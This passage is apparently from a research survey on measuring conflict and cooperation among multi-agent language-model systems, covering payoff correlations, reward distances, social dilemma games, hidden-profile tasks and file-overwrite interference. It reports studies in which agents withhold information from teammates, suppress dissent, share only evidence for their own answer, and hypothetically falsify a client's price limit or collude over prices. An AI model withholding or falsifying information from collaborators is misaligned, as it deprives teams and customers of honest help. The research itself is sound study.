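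$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{var}(C) - \mathrm{var}(D)}{\mathrm{var}(C) + \mathrm{var}(D)}$$

where $C$ is the common part and $D$ the opposed part. Their variances are about 0.56 and 3.13, so the opposed part makes up 85% of the total.

Suppose two agents play this game and both cooperate. Each gets 3 and neither harms the other, so there is no actual conflict. The potential conflict is still −0.69 because the payoffs have not changed. An investigator would expect conflict from the payoffs alone, but might conclude that the agents had the same goal after seeing only how they played.

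The result also depends on which outcomes are counted. Zizzo argues against counting only equilibria, the outcomes from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. The only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect, which gives them the same payoff and so doesn't show their conflict of interest. In this game, the correlation is 1 across the two outcomes in which the players make the same choice and −1 across the other two.

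The correlation also depends on how the outcomes are weighted. If each agent independently cooperates 90% of the time, weighting the outcomes by how often they occur gives a correlation of about −0.88. If the agents are instead copies of one model that make the same choice 90% of the time, cooperating together as often as they defect together, the same payoffs give about 0.19. Weighting by observed play therefore mixes the agents' behaviour into a measure of their interests. To measure potential conflict, it seems better to fix a list of outcomes that the agents could bring about, state the weights, and record the play separately.

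The bargaining pair shows how much this choice can matter. If the possible outcomes are deals at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 dollars, the correlation between the clients' gains is −1. Adding a failed negotiation as a sixth outcome raises it to −0.5, and giving that failure half of the total weight raises it to zero. An investigator who expects many talks to fail will therefore find less conflict of interest than one who assumes a deal.

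For larger groups, Zizzo proposes averaging the correlations of all the pairs. This average can mislead because more than two agents cannot all be strongly opposed to one another. If one of three agents strongly opposes the other two, those two must partly agree. The lowest possible average for $n$ agents is $-1/(n-1)$, which is only −0.1 for eleven agents, so a score slightly below zero could mean that a group has as much opposition as its size allows. An average can also hide one strongly opposed pair among many that agree, so it is useful to list each pair's correlation as well.

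Payoff agreement can help predict cooperation, at least in people. *Game harmony* (Zizzo and Tan, 2011) found support for this in tests on both well-known and randomly generated games.

### Distances between reward functions

Agents that act over many steps seldom have a simple payoff table. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function assigns a number to each step from one state to another. Two reward functions can look quite different but favour the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is favoured, and *potential shaping* does not either. Potential shaping roughly means adding a bonus when the agent enters a promising state and subtracting it when the agent leaves.

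Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores these differences. The calculation first replaces each reward function $R$ with a standard version:

$$R^*(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,\bigl(m(s') - \bar m\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the weight on later rewards. The term $m(x)$ is the average reward for leaving state $x$ by a random action to a random next state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. Together these averages cancel out any shaping. The next step is to correlate the two standard versions over a chosen collection of steps, and to convert the correlation $\rho$ into a distance:

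$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exactly opposed ones. The correlation of −0.69 in the prisoner's dilemma corresponds to a distance of about 0.92. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a distance of this kind can be zero for reward functions that assign different numbers, which makes it suitable for recognising equivalent goals.

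Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits *regret*, the loss that one reward function assigns to behaviour that is best for the other. For two agents, this bounds how much one agent's client would lose if the other agent ran the whole job in its own way. The guarantee holds only if the chosen collection of steps covers those that either agent would take when acting optimally. If the collection leaves out a situation that one of them seeks, the distance may be small even though their goals diverge there.

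They also explain why watching behaviour is not enough to establish that goals agree. Suppose a user prefers outcome $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, while an agent has learned to prefer $A$ to $C$ and $C$ to $B$. The agent goes to $A$, and nothing seems wrong. If $A$ becomes unavailable, the agent goes to $C$, the user's least favourite outcome. Two agents whose rankings differ in this way could work together peacefully as long as $A$ is available.

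EPIC does not account for which steps are possible in a particular environment. This is useful if the agents may later work in a different environment, but it also lets differences over impossible steps affect the result. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) developed a family of distances that take the environment into account. They showed that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, and that EPIC gives neither under their definition of regret, which covers all pairs of policies and not just the optimal ones. If the environment is known and stable, a STARC distance seems the better choice.

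Researchers designed both distances to compare a learned reward with the true one, so using them to compare two agents requires care. The bargaining copies, for example, can have objectives that match in form while their interests conflict. The distance is 0 if both reward functions refer to "my client's profit" and 1 if both refer to the price. The second version is the right one for measuring conflict, so an investigator must express both goals in terms of shared outcomes before comparing them.

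### Disagreement in a population

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure disagreement across a whole population of humans, AI agents or both. Their score is the probability that two agents picked at random hold incompatible goals. If all the goals are mutually exclusive, it is

$$P = \frac{\sum_{g<g'} 2\,n_g\,n_{g'}}{n(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $n_g$ the number that hold goal $g$. Ten agents split evenly between two goals score about 0.56, while a split of nine to one scores 0.20. For goals that are only partly incompatible, each pair of goals gets a conflict value between 0 and 1.

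Kierans and colleagues calculate the score separately for each *problem area*, because the same two agents can agree about one matter and clash over another. They multiply the conflict in each area by the geometric mean of the importance that the two agents attach to it, and then average over the areas. If either agent attaches no importance to an area, the pair adds nothing to the score for that area.

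In large groups whose members divide evenly among $k$ mutually exclusive goals, the score approaches $(k-1)/k$. Simulations confirmed this, with scores near one half for two goals and three quarters for four. Very small groups can score higher, and two agents with incompatible goals score 1. Scores from groups of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

Averaging over problem areas also makes the score depend on which areas are included. The bargaining agents might disagree completely about the price and agree completely about the delivery date, which gives an average of 0.5 if both matter fully. Adding three undisputed points, such as the colour of the invoice, would reduce the average to 0.2 if the agents cared about them as much as the first two. The weights help only if somebody assigns them honestly. The basic model gives every agent the same chance of selection, so a clash with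 a team's coordinator counts no more than a clash between two members who never meet.

The simulations show how the score behaves, but not how to obtain the conflict values. Where payoffs are available, the investigator could derive the values from their correlation. Otherwise the investigator has to judge how compatible two goals are, and the score can be no more reliable than that judgement.

### Stated goals and elicited preferences

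For language-model agents, the prompt is the obvious place to start. An investigator can list the outcomes an agent might bring about and rank them according to its instructions. This works well for the bargainers, whose prompts contain limits in dollars, but less well for the report writers, whose prompt leaves some outcomes unranked.

The agents themselves can supply the missing rankings. Suppose that two agents working on the report compare four outcomes in pairs. Both rank a complete report on time first and a complete but late report third. One ranks an on-time report with a gap second and an on-time report with a doubtful figure last, while the other reverses these two. The Spearman correlation between their rankings is 0.2. The agents agree on the best outcome but could disagree considerably about what to do if it isn't possible.

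One recent experiment suggests caution about assuming that such answers predict what agents do. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests five production models in a *collective-risk dilemma*. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units (an equal share is 20 per player), a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining savings with probability $p$. For players who care only about their average payoff, reaching the target is worthwhile for the group when $p$ is above one half, and contributing nothing is best when $p$ is below one half.

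In separate calls, the researchers asked the models whether contributing an equal share or contributing nothing would earn more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk. In the game, however, they contributed almost as much at low risk as at high risk. This gap alone does not prove that the models ignored the risk when they played, because a very cautious player might know which strategy earns more on average and still contribute to be safe.

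The games without any risk are better evidence. When $p$ is zero, a contribution costs the player something and helps nobody. Four of the five models contributed anyway. Huynh and colleagues then replaced the moral language in the prompt with neutral wording, and in a further version added that the player's own cash payoff was all that mattered. Average contributions per player at zero risk were as follows:

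| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

One sentence about the goal affected play far more than the wording of the rest of the prompt. For most of these models, generous play under the original prompt was therefore poor evidence of a preference for the group's welfare, because the group gained nothing from it. The study includes 3,950 games but only ten per condition, and the researchers tried only one phrasing of the goal. The prompts also did not show the running total, so some needless contributions may have been arithmetic errors.

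### Cooperation in social dilemma games

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which what benefits the individual is bad for the group. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example. Researchers often use such games to measure how cooperative a model is, because the payoffs are known and the choices are easy to count.

An early study of this kind, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, December 2024), showed that payoffs do not determine the result. Groups of twelve agents played a *donor game*. In each round, one agent of a pair could give resources to the other, which received twice the amount given. After twelve rounds, the richest half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before devising their own. This went on for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models that have since been superseded.

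Every agent had the same instruction, to finish with as many units as possible, but average resources rose over the generations only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not for Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Even with the same model and payoffs, Claude agents developed cooperation in only three of five runs. Those three runs began with average donations of 50%, 53% and 54%, while the other two began at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there may be a threshold for initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish one.

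The collective-risk study suggests that a model's cooperation with its own copies may not carry over to other partners. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every comparison game. When one copy of Qwen3-235B replaced a Gemini agent, the groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually stopped contributing in the last round. The Gemini agents contributed exactly their share, which left no margin for a defector. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 tended to contribute more than necessary, so they could cover the shortfall.

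Huynh and colleagues also paired each model with scripted partners that followed fixed rules. Only 186 of these 1,000 games contained perfectly optimal play, and in all 186 the best strategy happened to be paying an equal share. The models responded to their partners, but all except Grok hardly responded to the level of risk. A model that always pays its share helps when the group needs the money but wastes it otherwise.

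Games that measure cooperation should at least predict how agents work together on ordinary tasks. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested this with 41 open-weight models in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. Each model played six games, usually in two groups of five agents. A model's *cooperative profile* consisted of its average behaviour in each game.

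The same models then did scientific work. Four teams of two or three agents analysed a dataset in sequence and wrote a report, all drawing on a shared budget for computation. The data were synthetic, so the correct findings were known. Kumar and colleagues ran 17,388 simulations across 3,473 conditions, and another language model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table gives the estimated change in each score when a model's measured behaviour in a game is one standard deviation higher, holding behaviour in the other games and several measures of general ability constant.

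| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, where the lowest effort sets the reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contribution to avoid a collective loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Withdrawal from a pool that funds team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Extraction from a common resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (interval includes zero) |
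| Extraction where members can punish one another | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contribution to the group's pool | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the profiles predict team performance beyond general ability. The profiles do have some predictive value, but the directions of the associations make it hard to interpret them as measures of cooperativeness. Only withdrawal in the team production game is associated with all three outcomes in the same direction. Models that put more into the group's pool wrote less accurate and less complete reports, and models that took more from a common resource wrote higher-quality reports.

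Even the consistent result is hard to interpret. In the team production game, agents must withdraw resources to do good work, but every withdrawal leaves less in the pool that both groups share. Under the game's rules, if everyone withdraws the same whole number of units, both groups fail unless that number is at least 6 out of 10. An agent that withdraws very little therefore doesn't help its team.

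The large, opposite coefficients for the two extraction games also suggest that these measures overlap, in which case neither should be read alone. Each model has only one profile, so the comparison rests on 41 cases despite the thousands of conditions. The published regression has no separate term for other differences between models, which probably makes its intervals too narrow. Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a predictive association, not a causal one. All six games together take a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific run, so they may still be useful for choosing which models to test further.

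### Preferences that do not survive interaction

Agents do not always keep the preferences they bring into a group, although the measures described so far assume they do. Flint, Aiello and colleagues found this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (August 2026). Their agents played a *naming game*, in which two agents meet at random and each picks one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters.

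Any two partners receive identical payoffs, so their goals agree perfectly by the correlation measure. Agents differ in their initial leaning towards one word, before they have met anyone. The researchers measured this leaning from the probabilities that a model assigned to the two words. They also measured these probabilities for every possible memory, then used them to simulate groups far larger than they could run directly. Smaller experiments with the actual models agreed closely with the simulations.

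In tests of four models on eleven pairs of words, some groups of 24 copies of a model exaggerated a preference that the individual agents already had. Others developed a strong preference although the agents began neutral, and others settled on the word that the agents initially disfavoured. For the pair "her" and "his", individual agents had similar preferences across all four models, but groups from two of the models settled on "her" and groups from the other two settled on "his".

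Group size also changed the results. Individual copies of GPT-4o had no preference between "White" and "African", but the probability that a group would settle on "African" was 0.60 with three agents, 0.72 with ten, 0.98 with a hundred and 1.00 with a thousand. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more reversed this preference, so a test with two or three copies would have missed the reversal.

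Agents earned the same points for matching on any word, so the reversal did not come from a conflict of interest. Flint and colleagues call this gap between individual preferences and the group's decision collective misalignment. An investigator who measures goal agreement by interviewing each agent separately could find that they all prefer the same outcome and still be wrong about what they will choose together. The remedy is to elicit the preferences again during the work, from agents that have the group's history in their context, and at the group size that will be used.

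No one knows how often this happens outside the naming game. All the agents in a group were copies of one model, any agent could meet any other, and the researchers chose words they expected to reveal bias. When agents also gave short reasons for their choices, larger groups again developed stronger preferences, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals occur in that version too.

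### Roles, bad goals and familiar games

As the bargaining copies show, a goal agreement score applies to agents in particular roles, and even small changes of role can matter. At a risk of 10% in the collective-risk game, GPT-5.6 Luna normally contributed about 20 units, but only 7.7 after the prompt specified that only its own payoff counted. Comparing models without their prompts is therefore a poor guide to the conflict in a given collective.

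Agreement also doesn't show that the goal is a good one. Vallinder and Hughes point out that nobody would want agents for different firms to collude over prices. If several sellers' agents share the profits of a cartel equally, their payoffs have a correlation of 1, while their customers pay higher prices. The correlation correctly reflects the agents' common interest, but it reveals the conflict with customers only if the investigator includes them in the population.

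Finally, a model may recognise the game. Its training data probably contain many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and Vallinder and Hughes warn that some games may be more common in one model's data than in another's. A model could then repeat a familiar answer that has little to do with its behaviour at work. Huynh and colleagues removed the name of their game and its moral language, and most average contributions hardly changed. The models were therefore not responding to those words, but they could still have recognised the game's structure from its rules. Games with randomly generated payoffs, like those Zizzo and Tan gave to people, would be harder to recognise, especially if the choices looked like ordinary decisions in the agents' task.

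## Information sharing between agents

Agents with identical goals can still fail to help one another, because much of the help in a team is telling teammates what they don't know. Information sharing therefore belongs mainly on the cooperation axis. Measuring it requires a task in which members hold different facts and must combine them to find the right answer.

### The hidden-profile task

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the *hidden profile* task in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information. All members know certain shared facts, which favour a wrong answer. Each member also has private facts, which reveal the right answer when combined. Nobody tells the members which of their facts are private.

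Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four village leaders must choose where to evacuate:

1. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill. West City has hotels with supplies, and East Town offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks its trails. It looks like the worst choice.
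2. Each leader also knows one thing that the others don't. The river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked that truck.
3. Together, the river and the dam rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel. Only the driveway to North Hill remains.

Each private fact means little by itself. A leader who knows that the river is just below the bridge, but hasn't heard about the dam, might even find this reassuring and may see little reason to mention it.

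### Three measures of sharing

The *mention rate* is the share of private facts that members bring up in discussion. The *use rate* is the share that affects the decision. To estimate the use rate, an investigator can delete one fact from the transcript and have the members vote again. If the votes stay the same, the group probably didn't use that fact, unless another fact supports the same conclusion.

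A high mention rate doesn't guarantee a good decision. If the leaders mention everything except the fire, their mention rate is 75%, but the tunnel still looks open and East Town still looks best.

*Recovered accuracy* measures how far discussion makes up for the fact that no member knows everything:

$$R = \frac{\text{distributed} - \text{private only}}{\text{full information} - \text{private only}}$$

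"Private only" is accuracy when members answer without talking, each using the shared facts and their own private ones. "Distributed" is accuracy after members have talked, with the facts divided among them in the same way. "Full information" is accuracy when a member receives every fact at the start. If these accuracies are 30%, 50% and 80%, then $R = (50-30)/(80-30) = 0.4$, which means discussion recovered 40% of the accuracy the group lost because its facts were spread out.

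*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the fraction of a single agent's success that a group loses. In the same example, the loss is $1 - 50/80 = 0.375$. If members could reach 45% without talking, discussion would have added only 5 points and $R$ would fall to 0.14, but the loss would still be 0.375. Recovered accuracy therefore better measures what members gain from one another.

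### How much accuracy groups recover

Li and colleagues first released HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, in 2025. They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, running every task ten times with groups of three or four copies of one model.

Accuracy averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Before discussion, it ranged from 8% to 22% depending on the model, which is worse than guessing because the shared facts are misleading. Average recovered accuracy was therefore between 0.14 and 0.30.

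Task selection explains part of the gap. Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 was right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with private ones. This guaranteed a large gap before discussion, at least for that model. But they did not select tasks by how well groups did after discussion, so the groups' failure to close the gap is a real finding.

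In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark on 12 open-weight models, including two DeepSeek models from 2026. The table gives the percentage of individual votes that were correct. Recovered accuracy is calculated from the published figures.

| Group | Private only | Distributed | Full information | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (3 tasks) | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 | 0.54 |
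| GPT-4.1 (same 3 tasks) | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 | 0.31 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.7 | 35.4 | 59.9 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 18.5 | 39.5 | 88.1 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 15.8 | 47.4 | 93.3 | 0.41 |

With all the facts, DeepSeek-v4-Pro was far more accurate than the small, older Llama model, but groups of each model recovered about the same fraction of the accuracy they had lost without full information. People with all the facts were less accurate than GPT-4.1, but groups of people recovered more of their loss through discussion. The comparison with people is rough because it includes only 24 human groups.

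How group members communicate can matter more than which model they use. In the ordinary discussions, agents spoke in a fixed order. Babu and colleagues added a controller that detected disagreement, repetition and early agreement, then chose who should speak and whether to ask for new evidence or a challenge. With a controller that followed simple rules, DeepSeek-v4-Pro groups chose the right answer every time. The extra accuracy takes more computation because the controller sometimes tries out every possible intervention before choosing one. The controllers' scores are all multiples of 1/45, although the benchmark has 65 tasks, so the discussions with and without a controller may not have covered the same tasks.

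Babu and colleagues' second benchmark, on travel planning, shows a weakness of recovered accuracy. Average accuracy was 25.4% without discussion, 49.8% after ordinary discussion and only 36.6% with full information. Recovered accuracy is then about 2.2, which makes no sense for a measure of how much of a loss is recovered. The models apparently handled the facts better when they received them gradually than all at once. The measure works only when full information makes a task much easier, so papers that report it should always include the three accuracies.

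### Agreement without pooling

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, September 2026) suggests that final agreement in a group of language models is not a reliable sign that its members have shared what they know. Shao recreated 100 group discussions that people had held about the Wason card task, a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. Everyone sees the same cards, so the task is not a hidden profile.

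Shao created one agent for each participant and gave it that person's initial answer. The agents ran on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, in a chat mode and a reasoning mode, with three versions of the prompt and three repetitions of each. That made 1,800 planned runs.

The share of human groups that reached full agreement ranges from 24% to 57%, depending on how one counts people who never spoke. The fairest comparison covers the 45 groups in which every person took part. In this comparison, 51.1% of human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, but a different method that covered 98 groups gave almost the same gaps.

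More agreement did not mean more accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the groups in reasoning mode agreed, and 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. When Shao used the original cards but hid the agents' messages from one another, full agreement in chat mode fell from 87.0% to 31.0%, and agreement on a wrong answer fell from 32.0% to 4.7%. In reasoning mode, 91.0% of groups agreed even with the messages hidden, so they needed little communication to agree.

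These results cover one puzzle and mainly one model, although groups of Qwen3-14B also agreed more often than people. In a small trial with five groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents agreed less than people, so whether agents agree too much or too little may depend on the task. Quick agreement is a particularly bad sign in a hidden profile, because members who consider only the shared facts will all choose the same wrong answer.

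### Why a fact goes missing

A private fact can fail to reach the decision for at least four reasons, and only one of them is evidence of conflict.

An agent may fail to share a fact because it doesn't think the fact is relevant. Li and colleagues tested this explanation on 18 tasks by making every agent disclose all its facts in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the agents could evidently use the facts once they had them. Prompts helped less. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 reached 36.7% when told that members held different information and 46.7% when asked to share everything.

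Forced disclosure also makes agents share the facts before any answer has gained support, so it may prevent early agreement as well as omission. The standard prompt asked for only one or two sentences per message, so agents had to choose what to mention. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55% on the full benchmark, compared with 17.3% here, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information but fail to combine it. They tested groups of up to 100 agents on 30 computing problems, such as finding the largest number in a list divided among the agents. On the easiest problems, groups of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents earned 88% partial credit but had a success rate of only 62%. The conclusion is plausible, but this evidence is indirect, because partial credit on those problems measures whether answers are close to correct, not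 whether the agents received the necessary facts.

**The agent holding the information gives way to social pressure.** In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five agents choose between two job candidates. The shared briefing has three points for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical agent privately holds one more point for the weaker candidate and two more for the stronger, so it counts four against three and prefers the weaker candidate. If all five agents are like this and pool their points, the stronger candidate wins by eleven to eight.

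Each round, agents gave a public recommendation and could reveal one private point. A separate question asked for an answer that nobody else would see. Mansuri and colleagues counted an agent as withholding dissent if it had privately disagreed with the majority but publicly repeated the majority's answer. They call the rate of this behaviour $c$. In their mathematical model, a correct minority can win over a wrong majority only if $c$ is below

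$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

Here $a$ is how often agents that give way in public also adopt the majority's answer in private, and $\gamma$ is how much more often visible disagreement corrects agents than misleads them. With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, the threshold is about 0.55, so a group that hides 40% of its disagreements can recover from a bad start, but one that hides 70% cannot.

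Across nine AI models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, discussion helped less the further a group was above its threshold. The pattern also appeared on HiddenBench and a medical benchmark, but was unclear on a set of multi-step questions. The theoretical model underestimates recovery because it leaves out the evidence that agents reveal. The nine AI models did not include the year's strongest, and a private answer does not prove what a model believes.

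**The holder gains from withholding or falsifying the information.** An agent selling a used machine has good reason to hide that its client would accept 60 dollars. It might also claim that the client won't go below 85. Either act helps its client at the buyer's expense, so it is evidence of actual conflict, at least judged by the goals in the prompts. The other three causes are failures of cooperation, because the group goes without help and nobody gains from its loss.

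The causes can overlap. Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. The prompt gave no agent a reason to prefer either candidate, so although this looks like advocacy, the models may simply have considered the contrary evidence unimportant. GPT-4o-mini shared enough evidence to settle the question more often than the reasoning models did, but was less likely to answer correctly when it did so. Its groups gained more from discussion even though it was the weaker model.

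### Changing the incentives

A transcript alone rarely shows why a fact is missing. An investigator can narrow the cause by keeping the facts, the model and the message format fixed while changing the agents' instructions or what they are rewarded for.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Change that should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Not thought relevant | The fact never appears, and its holder's private and public answers match | Tell agents that each of them knows something the others don't |
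| Told but ignored | The fact appears, but votes that should change stay the same | Add a separate step for weighing the evidence |
| Social pressure | The holder's private and public answers differ | Reward or invite disagreement |
| Advantage | The holder does better if others lack the fact | Give all agents the same payoff |

In the hiring task, the investigator could first reward all five agents if the group chooses the stronger candidate. In a second version, one agent would receive a reward only if the group chose the weaker candidate. If that agent shared its evidence in the first version but hid or altered it in the second, the change in reward would be the likely cause. If the evidence were missing equally often in both versions, the reward would not explain why. The investigator would need to run each version several times because agents' behavior varies from run to run.

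Mansuri and colleagues varied the pressure to conform in a similar way. One instruction told agents that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement, another gave no guidance, and a third warned that contradicting the group would have negative consequences. Agents withheld dissent more often as the pressure rose. In a further test, the researchers set the rate of withholding directly. Making agents always follow the majority almost eliminated the benefit of discussion. Making them always state their own view helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that withheld dissent was not the main obstacle for the other three.

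Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, studied whether agents withhold information when they gain nothing by it. Ten copies of a model shared out 100 pieces of information, and each copy needed particular pieces to complete its tasks. A public directory listed which agents had which pieces, sending was free, and the agents were instructed to maximize the group's revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a perfectly cooperative group would, and groups of the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

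To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered all requests, o3 reached 95% of the optimum, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. They conclude that o3 and some other models actively withheld information.

The o3-mini results suggest another possible cause. o3-mini answered 95% of requests in normal play, but its performance fell from 50% to 17% when the system generated requests for every missing piece. The number of requests may have overwhelmed it, in which case it failed at least partly through lack of competence.

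A small bonus for each truthful answer improved the performance of models that had mainly failed to share. Because a bonus can also motivate an indifferent agent, this improvement is not evidence of conflict. If group revenue is the measure, the agents had identical goals and gained nothing by withholding information. The result therefore fits low cooperation better than conflict, unless the agents were trying to outperform one another. Yadav and colleagues tested whether hiding the others' progress reduced such rivalry, but the effects differed between models.

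### Why message counts mislead

Message counts are easy to collect but are a poor measure of information sharing. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, o3 groups exchanged 29 messages per completed task, compared with about 3 for Gemini-2.5-Pro groups. In total, the o3 groups sent roughly twice as many messages as the Gemini groups and completed about a fifth as many tasks. A very low number of messages per task isn't ideal either, since the perfectly cooperative group used 7.7.

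More discussion can also make a group less accurate. In Li and colleagues' tests on three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% after 5 rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Extra messages may repeat facts that everyone already knows. Human groups do this too. Babu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of hidden-profile studies in which groups discussed considerably more common information than unique information.

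Liu and colleagues adjust for group size by dividing the number of messages by the number of possible sender–receiver pairs. A value of 1 means that each agent sent every other agent one message on average. The measure does not reflect what the messages contain. Agents transferred about as much information through shared files as through broadcast messages, but solved fewer problems when they used shared files.

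A better measure of information sharing counts a message only if it gives a relevant fact to an agent that lacks it. In a hidden-profile task, the investigator knows which agents started with each fact, so these messages are easy to identify. In ordinary work, the investigator must work out what each agent knew from the files and messages it had read. Statistical measures such as mutual information and synergy can help detect dependence between agents, but they don't show why an agent left something out.

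## Task interference and competition for resources

Agents that share all relevant information can still disrupt one another's work. Two coding agents may edit the same function, or ten agents may use a server that works well for five. An investigator can measure the harm from the finished work and the time it took, without knowing the agents' goals. Identifying the cause does require knowing their goals, because the harm may be conflict if the agents wanted different things, but it is interference if they wanted the same thing and got in each other's way.

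### Counting interference from logs

Interference in shared work takes at least four forms, and each has a harmless lookalike.

| Harm | Evidence in the log | Harmless lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | Two agents complete the same step and the group uses only one result | A second agent repeats the step on purpose, as a check |
| Overwritten files | An agent saves a file based on an old version, and another agent's change disappears | The agent read the newer version and decided to replace it |
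| Incompatible assumptions | Each agent's change passes its tests alone, but the combined program fails | None, if the tests are sound |
| Undone steps | An agent reverses a change that another agent still needs | The agent reverses a mistake |

Overwriting is the easiest form of interference to define exactly. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) divides an agent's operation into three phases. The agent reads shared data, spends seconds or minutes generating its next action, and then writes the result. Suppose one agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for the 14th, although no part of the system has malfunctioned.

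Khan calls this *stale generation*. An agent that reads an item at time $r$ and writes its result at time $w$ has acted on stale data if another agent changed the item at some time $t$ with

$$r < t < w$$

and the new value differs from the one the first agent read. A log must therefore record what each agent read and when. A file's version history usually contains only the writes, so it isn't enough.

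In 300 sessions with GPT-4o agents, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the type of work. Khan designed the tasks at the two extremes to produce those very low and very high rates, so these figures are useful for testing the detector but don't estimate how common the problem is. Khan also reproduced a silent loss of data in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, so overwriting affects software that people use.

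The detector cannot determine whether the stale data affected the agent's result. If the user had changed the traveller's meal preference, the agent might have booked the same flight. To find out, an investigator could rerun the agent's step with the new value and see whether the result changes.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest published collection of failures in multi-agent systems, but it is less useful for counting interference. It covers 1,642 runs from seven frameworks on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. Six experts studied about 150 of the runs closely, and the team derived 14 types of failure from them. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the whole collection. Its agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77, where 0 is the level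 expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

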